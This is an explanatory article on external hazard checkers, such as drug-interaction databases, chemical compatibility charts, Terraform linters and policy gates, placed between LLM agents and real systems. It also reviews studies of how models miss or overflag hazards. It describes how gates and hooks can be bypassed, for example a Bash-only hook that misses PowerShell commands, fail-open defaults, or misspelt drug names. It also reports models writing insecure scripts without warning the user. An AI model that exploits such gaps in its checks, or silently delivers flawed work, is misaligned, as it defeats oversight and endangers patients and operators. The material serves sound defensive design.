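# External hazard checkers for AI agents: drug-interaction databases, chemical compatibility tables, infrastructure linters and compliance rules

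## What is a hazard checker, and how is it attached to an agent?

A hazard checker is software that compares a proposed action with stored knowledge of what is dangerous and returns a verdict. Hospitals run such software on prescriptions, and cloud operators run it on changes to their servers. In both places it was developed to check human decisions, but engineers now also put it between AI agents and the systems those agents act on.

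Suppose a clinic's agent writes routine prescriptions and chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a patient with a urinary infection. The patient also takes warfarin, which keeps blood from clotting. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which this antibiotic probably strengthens warfarin: it inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. The dose of warfarin that works is close to the dose that causes bleeding, so the combination can put the patient in hospital. General caution about antibiotics would not be enough for the agent to handle this correctly, because rifampin, another antibiotic, weakens warfarin. The mechanism is not fully settled either. According to *Venous Thromboembolism and Gut Dysbiosis*, clinicians know the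 problem well but cannot easily separate the part that gut bacteria play. A database entry doesn't need to explain the mechanism, only to name the two drugs and give some indication of how serious the combination is.

An agent, as Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025) define it in *ARPACCINO*, is software that reasons about goals and carries out actions to reach them. In the agents discussed here, a large language model does the reasoning. The model has no direct access to the pharmacy system. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and ordinary software around the model executes the request. The order might look like this:

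`order_medication(patient=4471, drug="trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", dose="160/800 mg", times_per_day=2)`

This structure makes checking practical because a program can read the drug from a fixed field, fetch the patient's other medicines and search for each pair in a knowledge base, meaning the stored facts or rules that a checker consults. The clinic's knowledge base is a list of interacting drugs. A laboratory agent's might be a table of chemicals that react badly together, and that of an agent that moves money might be a set of compliance rules. Reaching a verdict on a call often takes more than a lookup, but the checker still has the same parts.

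Some pharmacy systems would refuse the order even without a checker. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes tools that enforce their own rules from tools that execute any well-formed request. For example, an airline's cancellation function may confirm that a booking exists and then cancel it without an error, even if the airline's policy forbids cancelling that fare. A checker matters for tools like this one, because it would only repeat the work of a tool that enforces its own rules.

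### Three ways of attaching a checker

A hazard checker's verdict has no effect until someone decides what should happen as a result. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes verification, which determines whether a plan satisfies a specification, from enforcement, which covers what happens after a violation. The same drug-interaction database can support several kinds of enforcement.

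In the loosest arrangement, the checker is a tool that the agent may call. The clinic's agent could look up the two drugs before ordering, or go straight to the order. This guarantees only that an answer is available on request. If the model does not already associate the two drugs with bleeding, little in its context will prompt a lookup, so the agent is most likely to skip lookups where the model's own knowledge is weakest. A standing instruction to check every order reduces this risk, but the model still has to follow it.

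Alternatively, the surrounding software can run the checker on every medication order and automatically give the model the result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach small programs called hooks to fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic's *hooks guide*, a hook runs every time the agent reaches its point, whether or not the model would have thought to run it. Automatic delivery guarantees that the model receives the warning, but the model may still order the drug.

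According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs before a tool call can add a note for the model, but the model receives the note with the tool's result, after the call has run. A bleeding warning sent this way would reach the model after the order had gone to the pharmacy. To get the warning to the model first, an engineer has to hold the call back.

A gate holds back every relevant call until the checker has passed it. Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function:

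g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function reads the proposed call and the current records without changing anything or calling a language model. If the gate matches the call to a hazard in its knowledge base, the call does not run, whatever the model concluded. The agent receives the reason in place of a result and can plan again, perhaps by choosing a different antibiotic or asking a doctor. The gate does not guarantee that the agent will then find a good treatment.

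Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the call goes through the gate and the gate is working at that moment. A Claude Code hook that watches only the Bash shell never fires on a Windows machine without Bash, where the agent issues its commands through PowerShell. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if the gate crashes, so that bugs in the gate do not block good actions. This is called failing open. In Anthropic's software development kit, a hook that exceeds its time limit before a tool call blocks the call, which is called failing closed. In a hospital, failing open removes the protection without anyone noticing, and failing closed can delay urgent treatment, so neither default suits every action.

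A similar choice arises when a checker runs normally but cannot tell whether an action is safe. It can abstain and let the action through, or refuse whatever it cannot verify. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats this as an adjustable trade-off between allowing more correct actions and blocking more errors. The paper assumes an agent that is buggy or mistaken. An agent that deliberately tries to get around the check calls for a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

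Many systems use something between advice and refusal. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, can allow a tool call, deny it, or prompt a person. HashiCorp's Sentinel, a rule engine for cloud infrastructure, grades its rules as advisory, soft-mandatory (someone with the authority can override them) or hard-mandatory. An in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) divides its findings similarly. A language model acting as critic may confirm or discard advisory findings but may not overturn a hard one.

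A checker is advisory if the agent or a person may overrule its verdict, or if the agent may choose not to consult it. Going ahead despite a flag is called an override. These definitions don't depend on how good the checker is. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, gave agents working on a simulated electricity grid the same checker once as a voluntary tool and once as a compulsory gate.

### From expert systems to tool calls

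The practice of keeping specialist knowledge separate from the rest of a program dates to the 1960s. An early version of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function. The project's members recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that each new element or isotope meant editing the function, so they moved such facts into data that they could extend without changing the code. Programs of this type became known as expert systems. They paired a knowledge base, often made of if-then rules, with an inference engine that chained the rules to reach a conclusion.

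MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system, started out as a plan for a hazard checker. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how Stanford researchers in the early 1970s were working on MEDIPHOR, a program that warned of drug interactions. They wanted a companion program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. But the monitor would have needed data from three separate computers, for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and bacteriology. It would also have needed far more medical knowledge than MEDIPHOR, because recognising a poor choice of antibiotic takes some expertise in choosing one. The team instead built a consultation program that asked the doctor questions and recommended treatment. Anyone who builds a checker still faces both obstacles. The checker can only use patient data that reaches it, and an unsuitable antibiotic can't be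 described in one row of a table, as a pair of interacting drugs can.

Writing the rules was the slow part. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a system that diagnosed lung disease with 55 rules, none of them recorded in any medical textbook. Engineers elicited the rules from one specialist by working through a hundred cases. Feigenbaum thought such knowledge stayed private because the expert could not state it unaided: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." The MYCIN team repeated a similar process for years. An expert proposed a rule, an engineer entered it and reran old cases, and the expert then tried new cases until the system failed on one. The team had assumed that experts could add rules without looking at the existing ones, which proved only partly true. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) contrasted the field's "unrealistic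 expectations" with the results of actual projects.

The narrower idea of warning about drugs has lasted in hospitals. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) describes ordering software that checks a drug knowledge base while a clinician prescribes and raises an alert when it finds a problem. The clinician can often override the alert. Some countries maintain the knowledge centrally. For example, all Dutch hospital ordering systems build on one national drug database, the G-Standaard. The paper also discusses grading alerts by consequence, with separate grades for drugs the patient must not have, drugs that are acceptable under certain conditions, and drugs whose benefit outweighs the harm.

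Cloud operators arrived at much the same design from a different starting point. With infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform builds what the files describe. A program can therefore inspect the planned system before the tool builds it. A linter such as Checkov scans the files for known bad patterns without running them. Policy as code lets an organisation add its own rules in a language that a machine can evaluate, such as Rego. Romeo and colleagues give a small example of a rule that rejects any virtual machine without exactly four processor cores.

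Models that issue tool calls brought these lines together, since a drug order and a server change now reach the checker in the same form. Gates for agents are already sold commercially. AWS made one generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It intercepts the requests that agents send through a gateway and checks each against rules written in Cedar, another policy language. Rules in a further language, Dogwood, can also depend on earlier steps in a session, for instance by requiring an approval before a transfer (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

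### Counting what a checker catches

Several quantities describe how well a checker performs, and they are easy to confuse. As an invented example, suppose the clinic's checker screens 1,000 orders, of which 100 are truly hazardous. The knowledge base lists the hazard in 60 of those and has no entry for the other 40.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, hazard listed | 57 | 3 | 60 |
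| Hazardous, hazard not listed | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptable | 133 | 767 | 900 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous actions that the checker flags, here 57 of 100, or 57%. Clinical papers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of flags that point to a true hazard, here 57 of 190, or 30%. The other 133 flags are false alarms on acceptable orders. Coverage is the share of hazards in the domain that the knowledge base includes. If the 100 hazardous orders each involve a different hazard and the domain has no others, coverage is 60 of 100, or 60%.

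Coleman and colleagues use specificity where other fields might use precision. Specificity is the share of acceptable orders that pass without a flag, here 767 of 900, or about 85%. That sounds far better than the precision of 30%, which is the share of flags that fall on hazardous orders, but both figures reflect the same 133 false alarms. Acceptable orders outnumber hazardous ones nine to one, so an error rate of about 15% among them produces most of the flags.

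The three missed orders in the top row are failures of matching, perhaps because someone entered a brand name that the checker could not connect to its list. The 40 in the second row are failures of knowledge. When the checker flags nothing outside its list, and each hazard counts equally, the two combine by multiplication:

recall = coverage × recall on listed hazards = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

A tester who draws every test case from the knowledge base sees only the top row and reports 95% recall. If there were 400 unlisted hazardous orders instead of 40, the tester would still report 95%, although the checker would catch only 57 of 460 hazardous orders, about 12%. High recall on listed hazards therefore gives no information about unlisted ones. To estimate the second row, someone has to find hazards without starting from the list, for instance by tracing actual injuries back to the orders that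 caused them.

An order without a flag is not necessarily safe. In the original table, 43 of the 810 unflagged orders are hazardous. Similarly, a Claude Code hook that returns no decision has not approved the call, which still goes through the normal permission process.

### The case for outside knowledge, and the case against

Specialists can read an external knowledge base, unlike what a model has learned in training. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, stores each rule as data with the exact policy sentence it enforces, so an auditor can compare the two. An external knowledge base is also simpler to update. A pharmacist who learns of a new interaction can add an entry that applies to the next order, without retraining the model or changing the agent's code. Developers can test each revision, as the MYCIN team did by running a library of stored cases overnight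 and checking which recommendations had changed.

A deterministic checker also returns the same verdict every time it is given the same call, records and rules. Reddy and colleagues stress the contrast with using a language model as a judge, which adds another call to a model whose output can vary. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong if a rule is wrong, but a consistent error is easier to find and fix.

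Objections to hazard checkers date back to expert systems. One is that a fixed rule also applies in situations its author didn't intend. Coleman and colleagues mention the warning that a benzodiazepine and an opioid together may sedate a patient too heavily, which is sensible in general practice but of little use during an operation, when the patient is already under anaesthetic. Engineers can add an exception for the operating theatre if the checker has the patient's location, but each exception adds maintenance. Maintainers must also keep drug information accurate, comprehensive and current with limited staff and money. Cloud teams find policy languages hard to learn, and their rules become outdated as their systems change.

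Incompleteness is harder to fix with money alone, because experts sometimes disagree about what belongs in the list. Vega and colleagues note that some sources find no interaction between warfarin and oral amoxicillin, while many case reports describe abnormal clotting tests or bleeding in patients who took amoxicillin, alone or with clavulanate. An editor therefore risks adding false alarms by listing the pair or missing a real interaction by leaving it out.

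## How well do models recognise these hazards without a checker?

A checker is only useful for hazards that the model would otherwise miss. Researchers estimate how many there are by giving a model a list of drugs, a laboratory plan or a request for a server configuration, with no database to consult, and comparing its answer with a reference. Published scores range from 0% to 100%. Part of that spread comes from differences between models. Most tests used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since outperformed. Much of the rest comes from differences between tests, because naming the hazard in a list that is certain to contain one is far easier than handling a real patient.

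### Finding the one bad pair

Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, built 750 drug scenarios of three kinds, and three clinical pharmacists reviewed each one. The hardest kind listed four to six drugs, with exactly one interacting pair. LLaMA3-70B (2024) picked the right pair 68.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini (2024) 71.3% and MedGemma-27B (2025) 80.0%. Guessing would rarely succeed, because four drugs form 6 pairs and six drugs form 15. Even when the reference listed the combination as one to avoid altogether, the models missed the pair roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time.

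The models did better with fewer options. When asked which of two drugs interacts with a third, they were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real lists are often longer than the ones in the test. Blotske and colleagues put the average for hospital patients at 7 to 15 drugs, and 15 drugs make 105 pairs. Software that looks up every pair does not become less accurate as the list grows. The models also changed their answers from run to run. On the two-candidate task, the share of nine repeated runs that gave the right answer ranged from 74% to 94%.

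The answer key came from Lexi-Drugs, a commercial interaction database, so a checker that looked up the same database would score 100%. The test therefore measures only how much of that database the models have learnt.

GPT-5 did much better on a similar test. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* (Lee, Simon and colleagues, 2026) described 40 invented surgical patients to the free version of GPT-5, twice each, on 5 October 2025. Of the 80 answers, 76 (95%) covered the significant interactions and gave suitable advice. In three of the four failures, the model had answered correctly for the same patient earlier that day. In one of these three, it left out the effect of fluoxetine, an antidepressant, on how the body breaks down methadone.

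The 95% measures only recall. Every invented patient had an interaction, so a model that warned about everything would have lost no marks.

### False alarms in intensive care

Real medication lists contain many harmless pairs, and on these GPT-5 warned far too often. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, took the lists of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish teaching hospital in September 2025. They asked that month's version of GPT-5 to report only interactions that were major or contraindicated. For comparison they ran the same lists through the interaction checker of UpToDate, a clinical reference service. GPT-5 raised 726 alerts:

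| UpToDate's grade for the combination | GPT-5 alerts |
|---|---|
| X (avoid) | 21 |
| D (consider changing the treatment) | 59 |
| C (monitor) | 262 |
| B (no action needed) | 35 |
| No interaction listed | 349 |
| Total | 726 |

Only 80 of the 726 alerts (11%) fell in the two grades specified in the prompt. Nearly half were for combinations for which UpToDate listed no interaction. The 262 grade C alerts were milder errors, since those drugs do interact and the model overstated how much it matters.

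Despite all these alerts, GPT-5 missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D. If each of the 59 matching alerts covers a separate interaction, the model found about 70% of the grade D interactions.

The paper's headline statistics are harder to use. It reports a sensitivity of 69.8% and a positive predictive value (precision) of 81.5%, but neither measures detection. Both cover only the 84 patients with a serious interaction, and they compare whether GPT-5 and UpToDate gave each patient the same grade, D or X. The two labels also appear to be swapped. UpToDate graded 54 patients D and GPT-5 graded 63 D, with 44 patients in common. The sensitivity should therefore be 44 of 54, or 81.5%, and the precision 44 of 63, or 69.8%. The paper also gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which cannot be right if 84 of 101 patients had at least one.

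This analysis left out the 17 patients for whom UpToDate found no serious interaction. GPT-5 raised at least one serious alert for each of them.

The alert counts add up, but the 11% figure may underrate GPT-5. Nobody examined the 349 unlisted combinations individually, and some may be real interactions that UpToDate lacks. The researchers also excluded deliberate combinations, such as two or three drugs for high blood pressure, from the UpToDate interactions. They did not tell GPT-5 to do the same, so some of its extra alerts may be for those combinations.

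### Whole patients in general practice

A doctor reviewing a patient's medicines has to do more than spot pairs of drugs that interact badly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on this larger task, using the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England. For each patient, the model listed any problems and proposed an intervention, and an experienced clinician marked its answer. The model had no reference works to consult, so the study cannot show how much a drug knowledge base would have helped.

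The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, and 12 of the 71 in whom the clinician found none. Its answers did much worse when the clinician checked their content. The model identified the full set of problems in 121 of the 206 patients, and in 71 of those 121 it also proposed a fully correct intervention. Including the 59 patients it rightly did not flag, it handled 130 of 277 (46.9%) fully correctly. Among patients with a problem, the share was 34%.

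The perfect detection score is probably too high. The only clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient and may have been swayed by it. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had flagged the first time were flagged again in 96.4% of runs, but patients it had not flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9%. From this inconsistency they calculated that the model should agree with the clinician on about 88% of patients, compared with the measured 95.7%.

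The researchers then sorted 178 failures, spread over 148 patients, by cause. Only 25 were factual errors. The other 153, about six times as many, were failures to fit sound knowledge to the situation:

- In 51 cases the model was too confident given what it knew. For example, it advised withholding methotrexate from a patient who also took naproxen, without first asking the specialist who had prescribed it, although stopping could bring the disease back.
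- In 49 it applied a standard guideline without adjusting for the patient.
- In 30 it misunderstood how British healthcare works in practice.
- In 23 it chose a sensible goal and an unsafe way of getting there, such as stopping amitriptyline at once in a 76-year-old woman who needed to come off it gradually.

The set-up contributed to some of these failures. The prompt pushed the model to recommend specific actions, and the records contained no free-text notes, in which a doctor might have explained an unusual choice. A clinician judged that about 92% of the errors would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without further review.

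The same study includes a small test of fixed rules. To find patients with likely problems, the researchers had turned published prescribing-safety indicators into database queries. Each indicator describes a combination that general practitioners should normally avoid or a safeguard they should not omit. The clinician reviewed 73 patients who matched one of eight indicators and agreed in 51 cases (70%) that the problem needed action.

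| Indicator | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 7 of 9 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
| Combined hormonal contraceptive with severe obesity | 6 of 9 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |

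(The rows add up to 72 patients, one fewer than the paper's total.) Each row has only six to ten patients, so the exact percentages mean little. But the clinician always agreed with the rules about the two strict contraindications, and agreed least often about a missing blood test. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the clinician found some other problem that did need attention, so the rules were flagging patients who needed attention, though often not for the reason the rule gave.

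These indicators also give a direct estimate of how often the model misses hazards that are already written down. In a separate analysis of 52 cases where the clinician had confirmed the indicated problem, the model flagged every patient but named that problem in only 43. A query for the indicator would have named it in all 52, because the researchers used such queries to find the patients.

### Writing insecure infrastructure

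Studies of infrastructure code usually test whether a model avoids hazards in the code it writes. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 requests for configuration scripts, and 7% of the scripts were secure. Adding an explicit instruction to write secure code raised the share to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

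However, the researchers derived those requests from insecure scripts on GitHub and worded them to invite the same mistakes, for instance by asking for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm. A model that followed the requests exactly would therefore fail. The stronger criticism is that the models seldom objected. Without the security instruction, 75% of GPT-4o's scripts and 56% of Gemini's contained a flaw and came with no warning about it.

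Models also score low on ordinary requests. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and early 2025 write templates for 153 realistic tasks, then scanned the results with the linter Checkov. On average the templates passed 75.3% of the individual checks, but only 8.4% of templates passed every check that applied to them. The second figure is much lower because a template fails if it fails any one check. If a template faced nine independent checks and had a 75.3% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all nine would be 0.753⁹, or about 8%.

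Newer models still usually write Terraform that fails security checks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Opus model (version 4.5, going by its endpoint name) on 17 tasks in May 2026. The prompts either left out security, gave general advice about it, or named the exact checks that the file had to pass and the settings they required. When the prompt left out security, none of the three models' files passed Checkov. When it named the checks and settings, 31 of Claude's 134 files passed (23.1%), compared with 2 of Gemini's 106 and 2 of GPT-5.4's 146.

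A failed check is weak evidence of danger, though. The most common failures in this study were storage buckets that did not send event notifications and buckets without a copy in a second region. Some organisations require both, but a test server can work without either. Trivy, a second scanner set to report only findings of at least medium severity, passed 92.5% of Claude's files when the prompt spelled out the checks. When the prompt did not mention security, Trivy passed only 11 files from all three models combined, so the models needed explicit security instructions even under this more lenient standard.

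To compare models with people, Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners over 634 human-written templates and about 1,200 written by models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scanners raise more findings per resource (a server, a bucket, a network) in short files than in long ones, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Files from every model configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The gap was widest in files with a single resource, at 4.9 times, and in files with twenty or more it was too small to be statistically significant.

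Here too, many of the requests (52 of 100, by Shaw's count) called for an insecure setting, such as an open port for remote login. Without those, the models still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as people. Only 15 requests described a function without mentioning security. Shaw considers these too few to establish how models behave by default, and classifying the requests a second way changed the ratio for that group from 4.0 to 2.5.

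### Laboratories and emergency rooms

Tests of 2026 models on physical hazards are scarcer. *LabOPBench* (2026) includes 21 items on experiment safety and lists two scores for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.3% and 40.5%, and GPT-5.5 got 42.9% and 50.8%. None of the eight models did better than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 85% on the benchmark's items about experiment notes, so it did not struggle with laboratory material in general. Because there are only 21 safety items, a larger test could easily change the models' safety ranking.

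Laboratory hazards may also be hard to perceive. According to *LABSHIELD* (2026), they are frequent and often visually subtle, as with transparent glassware, and the damage is typically irreversible. A model that understands the danger of spills may still knock over a beaker it failed to detect.

*HealthCraft* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on simulated emergency-medicine cases. Claude failed at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. These requirements cover emergency care as a whole, so the figures are not comparable with the drug-interaction scores, but the models are about half a year newer than those in the hospital studies. Consistency was again poor. Claude completed only 13.8% of tasks in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 only 3.1%.

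### Missing facts and misapplied facts

An external knowledge base can make up for some of these failures but not others, and is best suited to supplying missing facts. In three of the NHS cases, gpt-oss-120b was wrong about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, implying once that it contained clopidogrel, once that it was a calcium channel blocker and once that it was an opioid. Looking the brand up in a drug dictionary would have corrected all three errors. A maintained database is most valuable for rare drug interactions and for guidelines that appeared after a model's training. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that models fail on both, though they do well on common interactions.

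A checker can also help when the model has the relevant information but does not use it. When asked to review complete GitHub scripts for security, the models Firouzi and colleagues tested found 42% and 51% of the flaws, and at least 67% with step-by-step instructions. Evidently they could identify many of the weaknesses they had written into their own scripts without comment. The models in the Terraform test failed most of the Checkov scans even when the prompt included the required settings. An agent can similarly break a company policy it has just read. A linter catches the flaw whether the model lacks the information or fails to use it, because the flaw is visible in the file.

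When a model misapplies a fact, it uses the fact but draws the wrong conclusion about the case. The NHS prompt included the fact that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. The model still treated a patient's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as an accidental duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one. The intended dose was 3.75 mg, which does not exist as one tablet. In another case, the model recommended restarting four heart medicines that an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty had come off nine months earlier. Each recommendation followed a standard guideline, but the clinician considered them inappropriate for someone at her stage of life. A checker that stored those guidelines would have made the same four recommendations.

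Stored knowledge might have prevented some of the 153 failures that Normand and colleagues classed as failures of context. In nine of them, the model overlooked a specific danger, such as methotrexate without folic acid, which one of the study's indicators covers. Another four involved abruptly stopping a drug that needs tapering, which a database could list. Adding these 13 to the 25 factual errors gives 38 of 178 failures, or about a fifth, that stored knowledge might have prevented in that study.

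Some of the remaining failures came from missing information about the patient, which no general knowledge base contains. *ChemTriage* (2026), which covers the review of chemical synthesis plans, argues that a reviewer must distinguish missing information from a confirmed incompatibility. If nobody has recorded a reactor's cooling capacity, the right response is to find it out. In one patient's case, the model advised a woman to stop taking her contraceptive pill because her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier, when it should first have asked whether she was still pregnant.

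If the record holds the relevant detail, a rule can include an exception, for example for patients on the palliative care register, but only if somebody has foreseen the need. The indicator for warfarin with an antibiotic targeted the right combination of drugs, but for three of the ten patients it flagged, the clinician saw no need to act.

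## How does a checker get from a proposed action to a verdict?

An entry for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole does no good if the patient's record lists warfarin under the brand name Jantoven and the checker cannot connect the two. Much of the work of reaching a verdict is preparation of this kind. Checkers for drugs, chemicals, cloud infrastructure and payments store very different knowledge, but they go through roughly the same steps:

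1. Extract the action. The checker reads the tool call, or the file that the call would put into effect, and picks out the parts that matter, such as the drug and the dose.
2. Translate names into standard identifiers, so that a brand name and a generic name lead to the same entry.
3. Look the identifiers up in a table, or evaluate a rule on them.
4. Grade the severity of any match.
5. Return a verdict, such as allow, warn, ask a person or refuse.

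Silent failures are more dangerous than failures that produce an error message, which someone can fix. When a step fails silently, it finds nothing, and the later steps treat the empty result exactly as they would a safe action.

### Drugs: names, pairs and patient data

Suppose the patient in the clinic example already takes seven medicines: Jantoven, lisinopril, metformin, atorvastatin, amlodipine, omeprazole and paracetamol. The checker reads the agent's proposed antibiotic from the tool call and the seven current medicines from the patient's record, then translates each name into a code for the active ingredient. In the United States, these codes come from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary that the National Library of Medicine maintains. Jantoven is a brand of warfarin, so its name maps to the same ingredient code as generic warfarin.

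Next, the checker looks up every pair of drugs. Each of n drugs can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n × (n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight drugs give 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. Seven of these include the new antibiotic, and the other 21 are between drugs already on the patient's list.

In practice the count is slightly higher, because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole contains two active ingredients. Each of them has to be checked against the seven existing drugs, which makes 14 new pairs instead of seven, and 35 in total. (The checker should skip the pair inside the product, since the manufacturer combined those two on purpose.)

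At least two of the new pairs should match. One is sulfamethoxazole with warfarin, because of the bleeding risk. Another is trimethoprim with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Both drugs in the second pair can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

Each match comes with a severity grade for the combination, like the letters from B to X in UpToDate's checker. The verdict depends on that grade and on a threshold that the hospital or developer chooses. A gate that refuses only grade X lets through every combination graded D, for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment. Refusing D as well blocks some treatments that a doctor could reasonably give with extra blood tests.

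A table of pairs has no place for facts about the patient, so separate rules compare the order with the patient's allergies, age, pregnancy status and laboratory results. Kidney function matters for this antibiotic because the kidneys remove it from the body. The US label advises half the usual dose if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is between 15 and 30 ml per minute, and advises against the drug below 15. Records often contain only the level of creatinine in the blood, so the checker has to estimate the clearance. A common method is the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

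clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For an 82-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6, clearance is 58 × 55 / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85, or about 23.5 ml per minute. The agent ordered the full dose twice a day, so the order breaks the dosing rule regardless of what else she takes.

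Translating names is the step most likely to fail silently. Suppose someone typed "warfarine" into the record and the checker found no drug by that name. It would have seven drugs instead of eight, so it would look up 21 pairs instead of 28. The seven missing pairs would include the one that causes bleeding. The result would still look complete, because it would contain a genuine warning about lisinopril and a normal answer for every other drug the checker recognised.

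A developer can prevent this by making "name not recognised" a separate verdict from "no interaction found". The same goes for missing patient data. If the record has no creatinine result, the dosing rule should report that it could not run. A developer can also restrict the drug field of the tool call to codes from a fixed list, so that a misspelt order produces an error, but this doesn't catch misspellings already in the record.

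### Chemicals: compound by compound, or group by group

A chemical checker could have an entry for each dangerous pair of compounds, as the drug checker does, but a catalogue of 6,000 substances contains about 18 million pairs, and chemists have tested only a small part of them. Chemists therefore also sort substances into groups that react alike and record what happens when one group is mixed with another. A timeline by NextMove Software (2015), a maker of chemistry software, includes both kinds of reference. It begins with Bretherick's handbook of reactive hazards (1975), which has entries for individual compounds. Later entries include the US Environmental Protection Agency's method for deciding which hazardous wastes are compatible (1980) and a compatibility program from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) (1998).

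NOAA's Chemical Reactivity Worksheet and its online database CAMEO Chemicals, both of which emergency responders use, check chemicals by reactive group. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* lists 68 groups, such as strong bases, ketones and organic peroxides. These form 68 × 67/2 = 2,278 pairs of different groups, few enough for specialists to write out. NOAA's *Alcohols and Polyols* lists 405 chemical datasheets for that group, so a single entry on alcohols and strong oxidising agents covers all 405 alcohols.

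Bleach and vinegar show how the two methods differ. The checker first has to translate "household bleach" into sodium hypochlorite, its active ingredient, and "vinegar" into dilute acetic acid. For compound lookup, it can then use CAS numbers, which are unique registry numbers for chemicals (7681-52-9 for sodium hypochlorite and 64-19-7 for acetic acid). According to the sodium hypochlorite entry in Haz-Map, a database of occupational hazards, adding acid to a hypochlorite solution releases chlorine gas, and adding ammonia releases chloramine gas.

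Even this entry depends partly on groups, because it refers to "acid" in general. A program that searches the entry for "acetic acid" finds nothing unless it also has data listing acetic acid as an acid.

CAMEO Chemicals makes that classification explicit by assigning every substance to one or more groups in a chart. For example, NOAA's *SODIUM HYPOCHLORITE* datasheet carries an alert for a strong oxidising agent, and acetic acid is a carboxylic acid. The checker finds the cell where the two groups meet and returns its hazard statements. If a substance belongs to several groups, the checker has to combine the statements from several cells. According to an archived NOAA leaflet on the Worksheet, these are short phrases that responders can understand during an incident, such as "Toxic/flammable gas generation". For longer lists of chemicals, CAMEO shows a compatibility table followed by a report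 on each pair, according to a Penn Libraries guide.

The chart's answer is less specific than Haz-Map's because it has to hold for the whole group of strong oxidising agents. Potassium permanganate is also in that group, but it contains no chlorine and so cannot release chlorine gas when mixed with vinegar. However, the chart also covers pairs that nobody has tested or written about.

A cell indexed by two groups also doesn't account for concentration, temperature or quantity. NOAA presents the hazards as possible outcomes of accidentally mixing two groups, which suits a spill or a storeroom. An agent that plans chemical syntheses mixes reactive substances on purpose, so a gate that refused every reactive pair would block much of its ordinary work.

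Both methods can miss a hazard without warning. Compound lookup depends on having the right number, and one substance can have several. Sodium hypochlorite also exists as hydrated crystals, numbered 10022-70-5, which a list that includes only 7681-52-9 will not match. A group chart can fail at the step that assigns substances to groups. Two of NOAA's 68 entries are "Insufficient Information for Classification" and "Not Chemically Reactive". Neither gives a checker a specific reaction to report, but the first means that the substance's reactivity is unknown and the second that it is inert. Software that reports both as "no hazard found" loses the distinction between missing information and safety, which *ChemTriage* asks reviewers of synthesis plans to preserve.

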